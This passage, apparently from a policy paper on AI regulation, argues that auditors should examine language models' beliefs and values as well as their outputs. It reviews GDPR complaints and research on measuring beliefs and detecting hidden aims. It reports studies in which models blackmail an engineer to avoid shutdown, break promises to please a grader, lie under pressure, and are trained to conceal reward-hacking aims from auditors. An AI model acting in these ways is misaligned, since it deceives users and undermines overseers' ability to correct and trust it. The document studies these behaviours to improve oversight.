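A useful precedent is a German case from 2013. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed the name of a company chairman, who had no connection with either. The suggestions partly reflected what other users had searched for, and Google had not designed them to state facts. The Federal Court of Justice still ruled for the chairman, because users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name. But Google had to act only after someone told it about a false suggestion.

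Wachter and colleagues want language model providers to have a broader duty. Providers would have to align their models with established facts and use varied, representative sources instead of favouring whatever appears most often in the training text. They would also have to report on how they did this and involve the public, especially on contentious topics. No single body, public or private, would decide what is true.

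Despite the paper's title, a company could meet much of this duty by following a procedure. An auditor could check which medical sources the health company used and whom it consulted without learning that its assistant relies on a limit of 2,000 mg. She would need a content-level audit to find out whether the procedure worked.

### Complaints about false statements on named people

EU law already requires accuracy about one subject, people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data must be accurate, and whoever processes them must take reasonable steps to correct or erase false data promptly. The privacy group noyb has cited this principle in two complaints about ChatGPT.

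In April 2024, noyb filed the first complaint, in Austria, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a much more serious falsehood. Fortune (2025) reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The complaint by noyb (2025) quotes OpenAI's own warning that its output "may not always be accurate" and treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR. On its page about the case, noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and retrain the model to eliminate such errors.

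By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web before answering. Dawn (2025) reported that it no longer described Holmen as a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. An output test would now find nothing wrong. A content-level auditor would turn off the web search and ask about Holmen in several ways, but might also find nothing, because a model can invent a story once without consistently relying on it.

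OpenAI told the Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, that it corrects such errors in two ways (*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). Where possible, it trains the model further to correct the false statement. Otherwise, it filters the information out of ChatGPT's replies. A filter may protect the person's reputation, but it does not change what the model learned.

Neither complaint is known to have produced a ruling. Both went to the Irish regulator because OpenAI has its European base in Ireland. Holmen's was still pending in November 2026, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, listed the earlier one as pending in late 2025.

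Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for breaches other than inaccuracy. Chiara (2025) explains in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that the Italian authority considered the inaccuracy a continuing violation and therefore sent that part of the case to Ireland. In March 2026 a civil court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the fine because Ireland had become responsible for the whole case before the Italian authority reached its decision. According to PPC Land, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

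*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that false statements by language models require no new rights or legislation. Existing defamation law treats an error the same way whether it comes from a person's mental slip or from a carelessly designed machine that the person controls. Defamation law may be enough for someone in Holmen's position. But both it and the accuracy principle protect the person a false statement describes, so neither helps a patient who receives false information about paracetamol.

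### The same conduct for different reasons

Suppose that two health assistants both tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance. One aims to keep patients safe, while the other aims to give whatever answer will earn a high mark, and the doctors who graded its answers in training gave high marks for caution. The two assistants will score the same on any test that such doctors grade. If the company then announces that users will rate the replies, and users like reassurance, the first assistant will still recommend an ambulance, but the second will start to suggest that the pain is indigestion.

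The argument for examining values generalises from cases like this:

1. Developers train and approve a model based on its conduct in situations that they can set up and grade.
2. Models with different values can behave alike in all those situations.
3. After release, a model will meet situations in which those values lead to different actions.
4. In some of these, the wrong action could do serious harm before anyone could correct it.
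5. A regulator who wants to prevent that harm therefore needs evidence about the model's values as well as its test results.

Developers judge models by their conduct, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence that models that behave alike can have different aims. The paper, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, an automated *grader* scores the results, and the model becomes more likely to do what scored well. It may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its conduct looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

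To tell these apart, the researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership insisted on honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

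| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. A second test tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, and the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

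The researchers also ran the experiment with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four stages of training and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

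The figures show that a model's good conduct can depend on what it expects a grader to reward, and that this dependence can grow during training. They do not show how often the released o3 would break a promise, because these versions had received no safety training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how a good test score can fail to carry over to other situations. In fictional scenarios, some older Anthropic models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases when the researchers gave it opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced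 it to about 1%.

Training on cases very close to the blackmail tests produced a good score on those tests but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. The researchers got an equally good test score from a training set about one twenty-eighth the size, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model trained this way also did best on the wider audits. Two models with almost the same score on the blackmail tests therefore behaved differently elsewhere.

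An advocate of output testing could reply that the wider audit was itself a set of output tests, so regulators just need more varied ones. More variety clearly helped here, but it would help much less with a model that aims to please its grader, because that model can pass any test in which it correctly guesses what the grader wants. Testers also cannot anticipate every situation. A year after the first blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

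Some researchers think far more is at stake than bad medical advice. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, which teaches them to game the grading. Højmark and colleagues found a growing tendency to side with the grader, though neither experiment tests whether such gaming could end in a loss of control.

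### Is "belief" the wrong word for a machine?

Some critics object that talk of a model's beliefs projects a human idea onto a program that predicts text. Wachter and colleagues come close to this view, since they think a model has no conception of truth and gives true answers only because of probability and human feedback. They still want a legal duty of truthfulness, because a false answer can mislead people whatever produced it.

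A content-level audit does not need the human idea of belief either. When the auditor concludes that the health assistant believes 2,000 mg is a safe dose, she is predicting that the assistant will put this figure in an app or a weekly plan even if nobody asks about doses, and she is wrong if it does not. Smolin and Wilder's predictions of this kind worked well for the most capable models but much less well for weaker ones, so the critics may be right about the weaker models.

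Talk of what a model believes or values can lead an auditor to expect too much consistency. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so an auditor who found it in coding could not assume that the same model would flatter patients.

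### Is good conduct enough?

Another objection is that a model's reasons don't matter if it behaves well. A shop assistant who gives the right change only because there is a camera above the till still gives the right change, and people rarely have to explain why they obey the law. This objection is a good one for narrow products. If the health assistant only read out drug labels, a regulator could compare its replies with the labels and ignore its reasons.

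Judging a model only by its conduct is inadequate when its good conduct depends on what a grader rewards, as it did for the late version of o3. A company that lets an AI agent manage its accounts for days relies on the agent to behave well when nobody is grading it.

The objection should still limit how regulators use an audit of values. If a model has done nothing wrong but seems to care mainly about its grader, regulators have better reason to test it further or restrict its unsupervised work than to fine its developer.

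### Checking a model against its maker's own text

An auditor who examines a model's values needs something to compare them with, such as the developer's description of how the model is intended to behave. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must give this description, called a model specification, to the AI Office. Some leading developers already publish theirs, including OpenAI with its Model Spec and Anthropic with its constitution.

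Kutasov and colleagues' work suggests how an auditor might use such a text. They tested whether models could recall what Anthropic's constitution says, whether they answered open questions about values in line with it, and whether they resisted blackmail. Models that recalled the text better also tended to do better on the other two tests, but knowing it did not guarantee good behavior. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

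A regulator that judged a model against its developer's own specification would not have to choose the model's values, and the developer could hardly call the standard unfair. But this would give developers a reason to write vaguely, because a company that promised more would fail more often. A law could reduce this problem by listing subjects that every specification must cover, such as when the model may deceive a user.

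A specification is much less useful for checking facts. The health company could promise that its assistant will be honest and careful about medicines, but the assistant could sincerely pass on the false limit. The auditor would still have to look up the right dose on the drug label.

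## Whether a model's beliefs and values can be measured

An auditor can look up the right dose in a minute, but she needs much longer to find out which dose the assistant relies on. If a regulator fails the product because of her findings, the company's lawyers will ask how she knows. Researchers have several ways to measure what a model believes or values, and each can go wrong in a different way.

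### What would count as a belief

An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by asking them to choose one and paying them a dollar if it happens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about money. They recommend looking inside the model for a pattern that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when it produces an answer. They set four requirements for calling such a pattern belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

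*Accuracy* means that the measurement gives the right result for settled facts that the model almost certainly learned. Before the auditor measures what the assistant believes about 2,000 mg, she should test her method on the claim that paracetamol relieves pain. If the method indicates that the assistant rejects this claim, the method is probably at fault. The test needs a claim whose truth is known, so she could not use the claim that most people gain nothing from multivitamins, which Herrmann and Levinstein give as an example of an unsettled question.

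The results should also be consistent with one another, a requirement called *coherence*, because a method whose results change with the wording is measuring the wording rather than the belief. If the method finds that the assistant accepts that an adult may take 2,000 mg at once, it should also find that the assistant accepts four 500 mg tablets at once and rejects the statement that an adult may not take 2,000 mg.

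*Uniformity* means that one method works across subjects. The auditor can check her method on capital cities and common medicines, where she knows what the model should believe, but she also wants to use it on claims where she doesn't know. She can rely on it there only if the model represents truth in much the same way for both kinds of claims. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that it may not. In one experiment, the pattern that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements contained "not".

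The last requirement is *use*, which means the model must rely on the pattern when it answers. The auditor could alter the assistant's activations so that they mark the 2,000 mg claim as false, then ask for the pill-reminder app again. If the app still accepts 2,000 mg, she has probably altered something the assistant doesn't rely on. This is the hardest requirement to test, because nobody can fully explain how a model's representations produce its answers.

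In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Behavioural methods have since worked better than the two researchers expected, at least on capable models.

### Inferring a belief from many answers

Smolin and Wilder inferred models' beliefs about kidney disease from 16 replies per patient. They used the same method for two other questions: whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. In three of the 16 prompts, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be yes, and in the other 13 they asked it to make a decision.

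Many of the decisions are the same choice in different words. One prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 10%. Another is a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The bet breaks even at a 10% chance, so a model that maximizes expected points should either screen the patient and take the bet, or do neither.

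The model's degree of belief that the answer is yes is a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. For each decision, the researchers use *z* to estimate the probability *p* that the model says yes:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β × log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

For a given prompt, α and β are the same for every patient. The researchers require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

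Suppose that for one screening prompt α is 4.4 and β is 2. If *z* is 0.05 for a patient, the formula gives an 18% chance that the model recommends screening, and if *z* is 0.20, the chance is 84%. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is about 0.10, so it follows the 10% rule, with some noise.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they worked out *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the replies. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. They also stayed accurate when the researchers estimated the formula on two of the tasks and applied it to the third, which is some evidence of uniformity.

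For the best models, an auditor may not need all 16 prompts, because a single request for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set. That shortcut is riskier with weaker models, because some of them required a higher probability of disease to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested.

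A belief may also depend on what the model has just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An auditor's measurement of a belief in one conversation therefore partly reflects what the model happened to write in that conversation.

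To use this method on the health assistant, the auditor could write several hundred claims about medicines, some true and some false, and ask the assistant a set of questions about each. She would then estimate *z* for the claim about 2,000 mg. This is a reasonable extension, but Smolin and Wilder tested the method on uncertain cases and single decisions, not on facts that a model had learned wrongly.

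### Asking what and asking why

An auditor can't assume that a capable model can report why it made a choice, even if it can report how likely it thinks something is. The models that Freedman and Toni tested often misreported which rating had decided their choice between two drugs. The researchers checked their own estimates of the deciding rating by removing information.

Researchers took 314 cases in which the rating the model named to explain its choice differed from the one their estimates identified, then hid one of the two ratings and asked again. The model's choice changed in 59.2% of cases when they hid the rating their estimates had identified, and in 36.0% when they hid the one the model had named. The estimates were therefore usually a better guide than the model's own explanation, though the explanation was still informative.

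Some of the mismatches also occurred in near-ties. In the quarter of cases where two ratings mattered almost equally, the model named a different rating from the researchers' estimate 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% where one rating clearly mattered most. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant detail, the symmetry of its packaging, the models named packaging as the main reason in only about 0.3% of cases.

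Smolin and Wilder's result may differ partly because Freedman and Toni used smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. But the questions also differ, since a model that gives the probability of kidney disease is reporting a judgement about a patient, while one that explains its choice of drug is reporting on its own workings. On this evidence, an auditor can learn a good deal by asking the health assistant how likely a dose is to cause harm. To find out why it recommended the dose, she would do better to change the facts and see whether the recommendation changes.

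### Telling a lie from a mistake

An assistant that wrongly tells a patient to take 2,000 mg of a drug may be mistaken about the dose limit, or it may have learned the correct limit and still give a different answer. The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, distinguishes mistakes from lies by comparing a model's answers about the same fact with and without pressure to lie.

Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The tester first gives the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press release for someone the truth would embarrass. The tester then asks about the fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program records a lie if the claim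 made under pressure differs from the belief, and an error if the belief is false.

MASK would classify the health assistant as honest but wrong, because it gives the same false limit whether or not it is pressured. Another assistant might answer neutral questions with the correct limit of 1,000 mg, but call 2,000 mg a safe single dose when writing an advertisement for a painkiller brand. MASK would classify that assistant as accurate but lying. A regulator would want to treat the two assistants' companies differently, since better data might correct the first assistant's false belief but would not stop the second from lying.

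*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure that the benchmark applies, including asking a model to defend a falsehood it has already told, to invent statistics, and to continue a draft that contains false statements.

In March 2025, Ren and colleagues found that the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The difference between knowledge and honesty may be a more lasting result. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A regulator who tested only factual knowledge could therefore have approved the more dishonest models.

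MASK has limits as a legal test. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. MASK does not count omissions or evasions as lies, so an assistant that knew a dose could damage the liver and failed to mention it would pass. The method also assumes that the model answers the neutral questions sincerely. If the model lied in those answers too, giving the same false answer as under pressure, MASK would record an honest mistake.

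### Reading a belief from a model's activations

A probe could in principle avoid that problem, because it does not depend on what the model chooses to write. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. To train a probe, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. If there were only two activations, *x* and *y*, the formula would be:

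probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b* until the result is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements outside the training set.

Suppose that *x* is high when a statement's main words often appear together in ordinary text, and that *y* is 1 when the model treats the statement as true and −1 when it treats it as false. The researcher trains on many statements like "Paracetamol relieves pain" and "Paracetamol cures diabetes". An "association probe" with weights of 2 and 0 and a constant of −3 fits them well. So does a "truth probe" with weights of 0 and 3 and a constant of 0. Only statements containing "not" tell the two apart:

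| Statement | *x* | *y* | Association probe | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol relieves pain | 3 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Paracetamol cures diabetes | 0 | −1 | 5% | 5% |
| Paracetamol does not relieve pain | 3 | −1 | 95% | 5% |
| Paracetamol does not cure diabetes | 0 | 1 | 5% | 95% |

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar result with real probes. They re-examined a method that had reached over 80% accuracy on common facts, using data that contained no negated statements. When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

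Adding negations to the training data is easy, but many other properties correlate with truth. Most true statements in a researcher's data set are also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West, and a probe might learn to detect one of these properties instead of truth. If the health assistant's false limit were a common belief on internet forums, a probe that detects popular claims would mark it as true regardless of what the assistant relied on.

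### How deeply a model holds a claim

Researchers can test these methods by deliberately giving a model a false belief and checking whether the methods detect it. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to an inverse cube law of gravity. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false.

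The probe gave much the same result when the researchers only stated the false fact in the prompt, even though the models often abandoned such facts in an argument. It could detect that a model was treating a claim as true for the moment, but not how firmly the model held it. An auditor would need to argue with the health assistant as well as probe it.

Telling a model to be more careful reveals little. Researchers warned models trained on false documents that someone had just taught them something untrue and told them to answer from first principles. The models gave up their false beliefs only slightly more often. Giving them more time to reason made almost no difference. One model considered the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F and still settled on 450°F.

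Some beliefs appeared in one kind of task but not in another. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. Sutradhar and Roger trained models to accept whatever facts their instructions contained. The resulting beliefs were firmer than those produced by an ordinary prompt, but still gave way when someone kept disputing them. A patient who argues with an assistant may therefore get a different answer from one who accepts its first reply.

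Slocum and colleagues also tried to build a probe to distinguish planted falsehoods from things a model had learned normally. It worked for most of the facts but failed on the most plausible ones, including all those set after the model's training data ended. Where it succeeded, it may have been detecting the style of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Training the probe also required a list of falsehoods the researchers had already put into that same model, and an auditor has no such list for the health assistant.

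### Giving a model a values questionnaire

Values are harder to measure because there is often no right answer to check the method against. Many researchers use surveys from psychology. A common framework, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, sorts human motives into ten basic values, including security, achievement, power and benevolence.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten value scales. They conclude that models have values, and that advanced models share a narrow, idealised set that no country's population resembles. Most leading models came closest to the rarest of five human types, which makes up about 10% of people and scores high on excitement, power and independence.

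Their figures suggest more variety than this conclusion implies. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.54 from the human average and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 from it, so the two models must be at least 0.97 apart. That is nearly twice the average distance between humans, which the researchers report as 0.53.

Zhang and colleagues also say that models swing between opposite views after small changes in wording. In their main demonstration, they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to guess which emoji belonged to a tweet, repeating each question five times with the same wording. On more than half of the questions, the five answers were not all the same. This is a good reason to ask every question several times, but it is weak evidence about how rewording affects values, because the test neither reworded its questions nor asked about values.

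In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested whether rewording a survey changes models' answers. They gave eight models from six companies an 18-item survey on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, then gave them a paraphrased version. The average scores hardly changed. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 and typically differed by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 5. These are averages over several items and ten runs, so answers to single items may have changed more.

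Changing the models' context had a larger effect than paraphrasing. In a second survey, with 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature and authority, all the models agreed on 53. Telling a model "You are a tax accountant" moved it towards hierarchical views of authority. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care shifted more than half of the positions. After a 60-message conversation between two copies of the same model, scores rose on all four scales of the first survey. An auditor who surveyed the health assistant without its usual instructions could therefore get a stable result that did not describe the product patients use.

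Both studies found that models differ from people and vary less than people do, but their descriptions of the difference are hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues placed the larger models near the more optimistic and open-minded human types, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models describe the world as less good and less safe than people do. The surveys measure different things, so both results may be right, but a regulator who wanted one description of a model's outlook would get a different one depending on the questionnaire.

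It is also unclear how a model's survey answers relate to its behavior. A person who thinks the world is dangerous may well lock the door at night, but nobody has established what a model with the same score will do. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models whose stated moral views became more relativist tended to give more safe replies to dangerous requests. These models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, so the survey may have measured a general readiness to refuse.

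### Whether ratings, choices and free answers agree

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the usual ways of measuring values give the same result. It used 5,144 situations, from everyday quarrels to dilemmas about AI, and 35 versions of open models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own answer.

In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose, it preferred a different response in all eight comparisons. The answer it wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control. An auditor could report any of these three results as the model's priority.

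To avoid this, the researchers set rules in advance, called a *measurement contract*, for what conclusions each kind of answer can support. A rating is evidence only of what a model endorses in isolation. A choice counts as stable only if the model makes it again when the options appear in the opposite order. The researchers would report a general result for a model only if it gave enough usable answers in all four collections of situations and the effect did not depend on any one collection. If a model did not give usable answers, they recorded the result as missing rather than treating the model as inconsistent.

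Only 17 of the 35 versions gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. Many of the others were raw models, not trained to follow instructions. Among the 17, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ten of the 17 met all the conditions for a general result. Ratings are therefore useful evidence about choices, but a regulator who relied on them to predict choices would often be wrong.

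Questionnaires did much worse. For the 14 versions with enough data, the order of a model's values on a standard 40-item questionnaire was almost unrelated to the order in its free answers (correlation 0.04). The way researchers score free text may be part of the problem. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scorers on the same answers. One found no value in almost half of them, while the other four found at least one in 96% or 97%. Three human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so people could not easily settle which scorer was right.

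The models did show one strong and steady preference. In all 17 versions that met the conditions for this test, the model favoured its own earlier answer over human-written alternatives. This could be a sign of stable values, but it could also be only a preference for the model's own style.

This comparison still relies entirely on text about imaginary situations. Experiments that require a model to act, such as those in *AI Revealed Preferences*, come closer to what a regulator cares about. Chetvergov and colleagues also predicted ratings and choices from the models' internal activations, most accurately after the model had begun to answer. They caution that this does not show that those activations caused the choices.

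### What a regulator could rely on now

The case for measurement is strongest when a capable model is tested on a factual claim with an agreed right answer, and the auditor already knows which claim to examine. She can ask the model how likely the claim is to be true, set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, and argue with the model to see whether it changes its answer. If the health assistant uses 2,000 mg in all of these tests, a regulator would have good grounds to fail it, and the company could repeat the tests. Passing these tests is weaker evidence, because the belief may still appear in a task she did not try.

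A regulator could also compare how often models lie about checkable facts under specified kinds of pressure. A strict legal limit on this rate would be harder to defend while the automatic verdict is wrong or doubtful in one case in seven, although people could check the cases that decide whether a model passes. Probes are not yet reliable enough to justify failing a product without other evidence. They are better suited to helping an auditor decide where to test the model's behaviour.

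Beliefs about disputed questions are only partly measurable. An auditor can record whether a model's answers consistently state that multivitamins are useless, and how easily those answers change. She cannot use such questions to check her method, and nobody can judge the belief right or wrong until experts agree.

Regulators can measure some of a model's values if they define them as narrow tendencies in behavior, such as how often an assistant approves a forbidden dose when the user insists, or how often an agent breaks a promise to finish a task. The results hold only for the situations tested, so tests should include the kinds of instructions and long conversations that real users will bring. No current method can support a legal finding that a model values safety above achievement, or that it cares more about patients than about winning the patients' approval. Lawmakers who want to require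 such priorities will have to specify the situations in which they should change what the model does.

These judgements also rest on the assumption that the model is not trying to mislead the person measuring it. An auditor looking for aims that a developer did not disclose cannot make this assumption.

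## Whether auditors can find aims the developer did not disclose

An auditor who suspects that the health assistant has the wrong limit for paracetamol can ask about it and check the answer against a drug label. But suppose the assistant also steers patients towards one brand of painkiller, either because the company is hiding a deal with the manufacturer or because training produced this behaviour without anyone noticing. The behaviour isn't listed in the risk file, and the auditor has no particular reason to ask about brands. She has to look for an aim without knowing what it is or whether there is one.

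Researchers test how well auditors can find undisclosed aims by planting one in a model and seeing whether people who know nothing about the aim can find it.

### A planted aim and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the mistakes of the automated grader that scored its answers. They first had it read invented documents describing these supposed mistakes, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes, and it went on to exploit others it had only read about. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the grader rather than a few separate habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim when questioned.

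Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that a person can try to interpret.

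Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The search may also have been unusually easy because the training data included the invented documents. If the health assistant learned to favour a brand from thousands of ordinary forum posts, no single document would reveal the aim.

### How well automated auditors do

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that could start afresh each time, which allowed more than 11,000 investigations.

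The researchers made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained half of the models on sample conversations and half on invented documents that described the behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary replies. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic, appear only in certain circumstances. Many models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them to conceal it. Penalising disclosure worked better than only giving examples of answers that concealed the behaviour.

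The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation and write that model's instructions, and in most runs it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour.

Three of the tools let the agent write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or give it raw text to continue outside the format of a conversation. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in an unfamiliar format.

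| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| One of the three unusual formats | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The first words of the reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
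| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The unusual formats made a difference only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. On its own, the agent never tried raw text in two-thirds of the runs where that option was available.

Steering adds numbers to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction, here towards honesty. It often made the models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. Other white-box tools did better on some models. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents and its training had not penalised confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They barely helped with the equivalent models trained on conversations. When training had penalised confessions, the agent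 did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

The way a model acquired its behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool did. With raw text and a helper, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall success rate with that combination was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The hardest group consisted of models that learned from conversations and whose training penalised confessions. On that group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

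Nobody knows which group most resembles a model whose aim arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real cases, because brief training on one behaviour leaves unusually clear traces.

The agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might well have pursued the hint, so these rates are a poor guide to what the best auditors can do.

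Petri turns written scenarios into long conversations with a model and picks out the most worrying ones. Agents that read its summaries were much better than agents with chat alone at spotting models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs against 17), but worse at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals (37 runs against 60). They tended to follow up the concerns in the summaries and explore less for themselves. The standard scenarios in Petri's first version mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage, so an auditor who relied on them would learn little about how a model treats painkiller brands. Anthropic announced a second version, with 70 new scenarios, on its *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026.

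People are still better than automated agents at some of this auditing. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a trial of pre-release auditing caught models that committed sabotage openly, but only because people read the transcripts. Automated agents working alone missed the subtler sabotage.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a model's replies. White-box access lets them mount stronger attacks, interpret activations and train a copy of the model further. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how the developer built the model, such as its data, code and internal test results.

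*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest claim, that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. The advantages of black-box access are that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice and that the same method works whatever is inside the system. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access.

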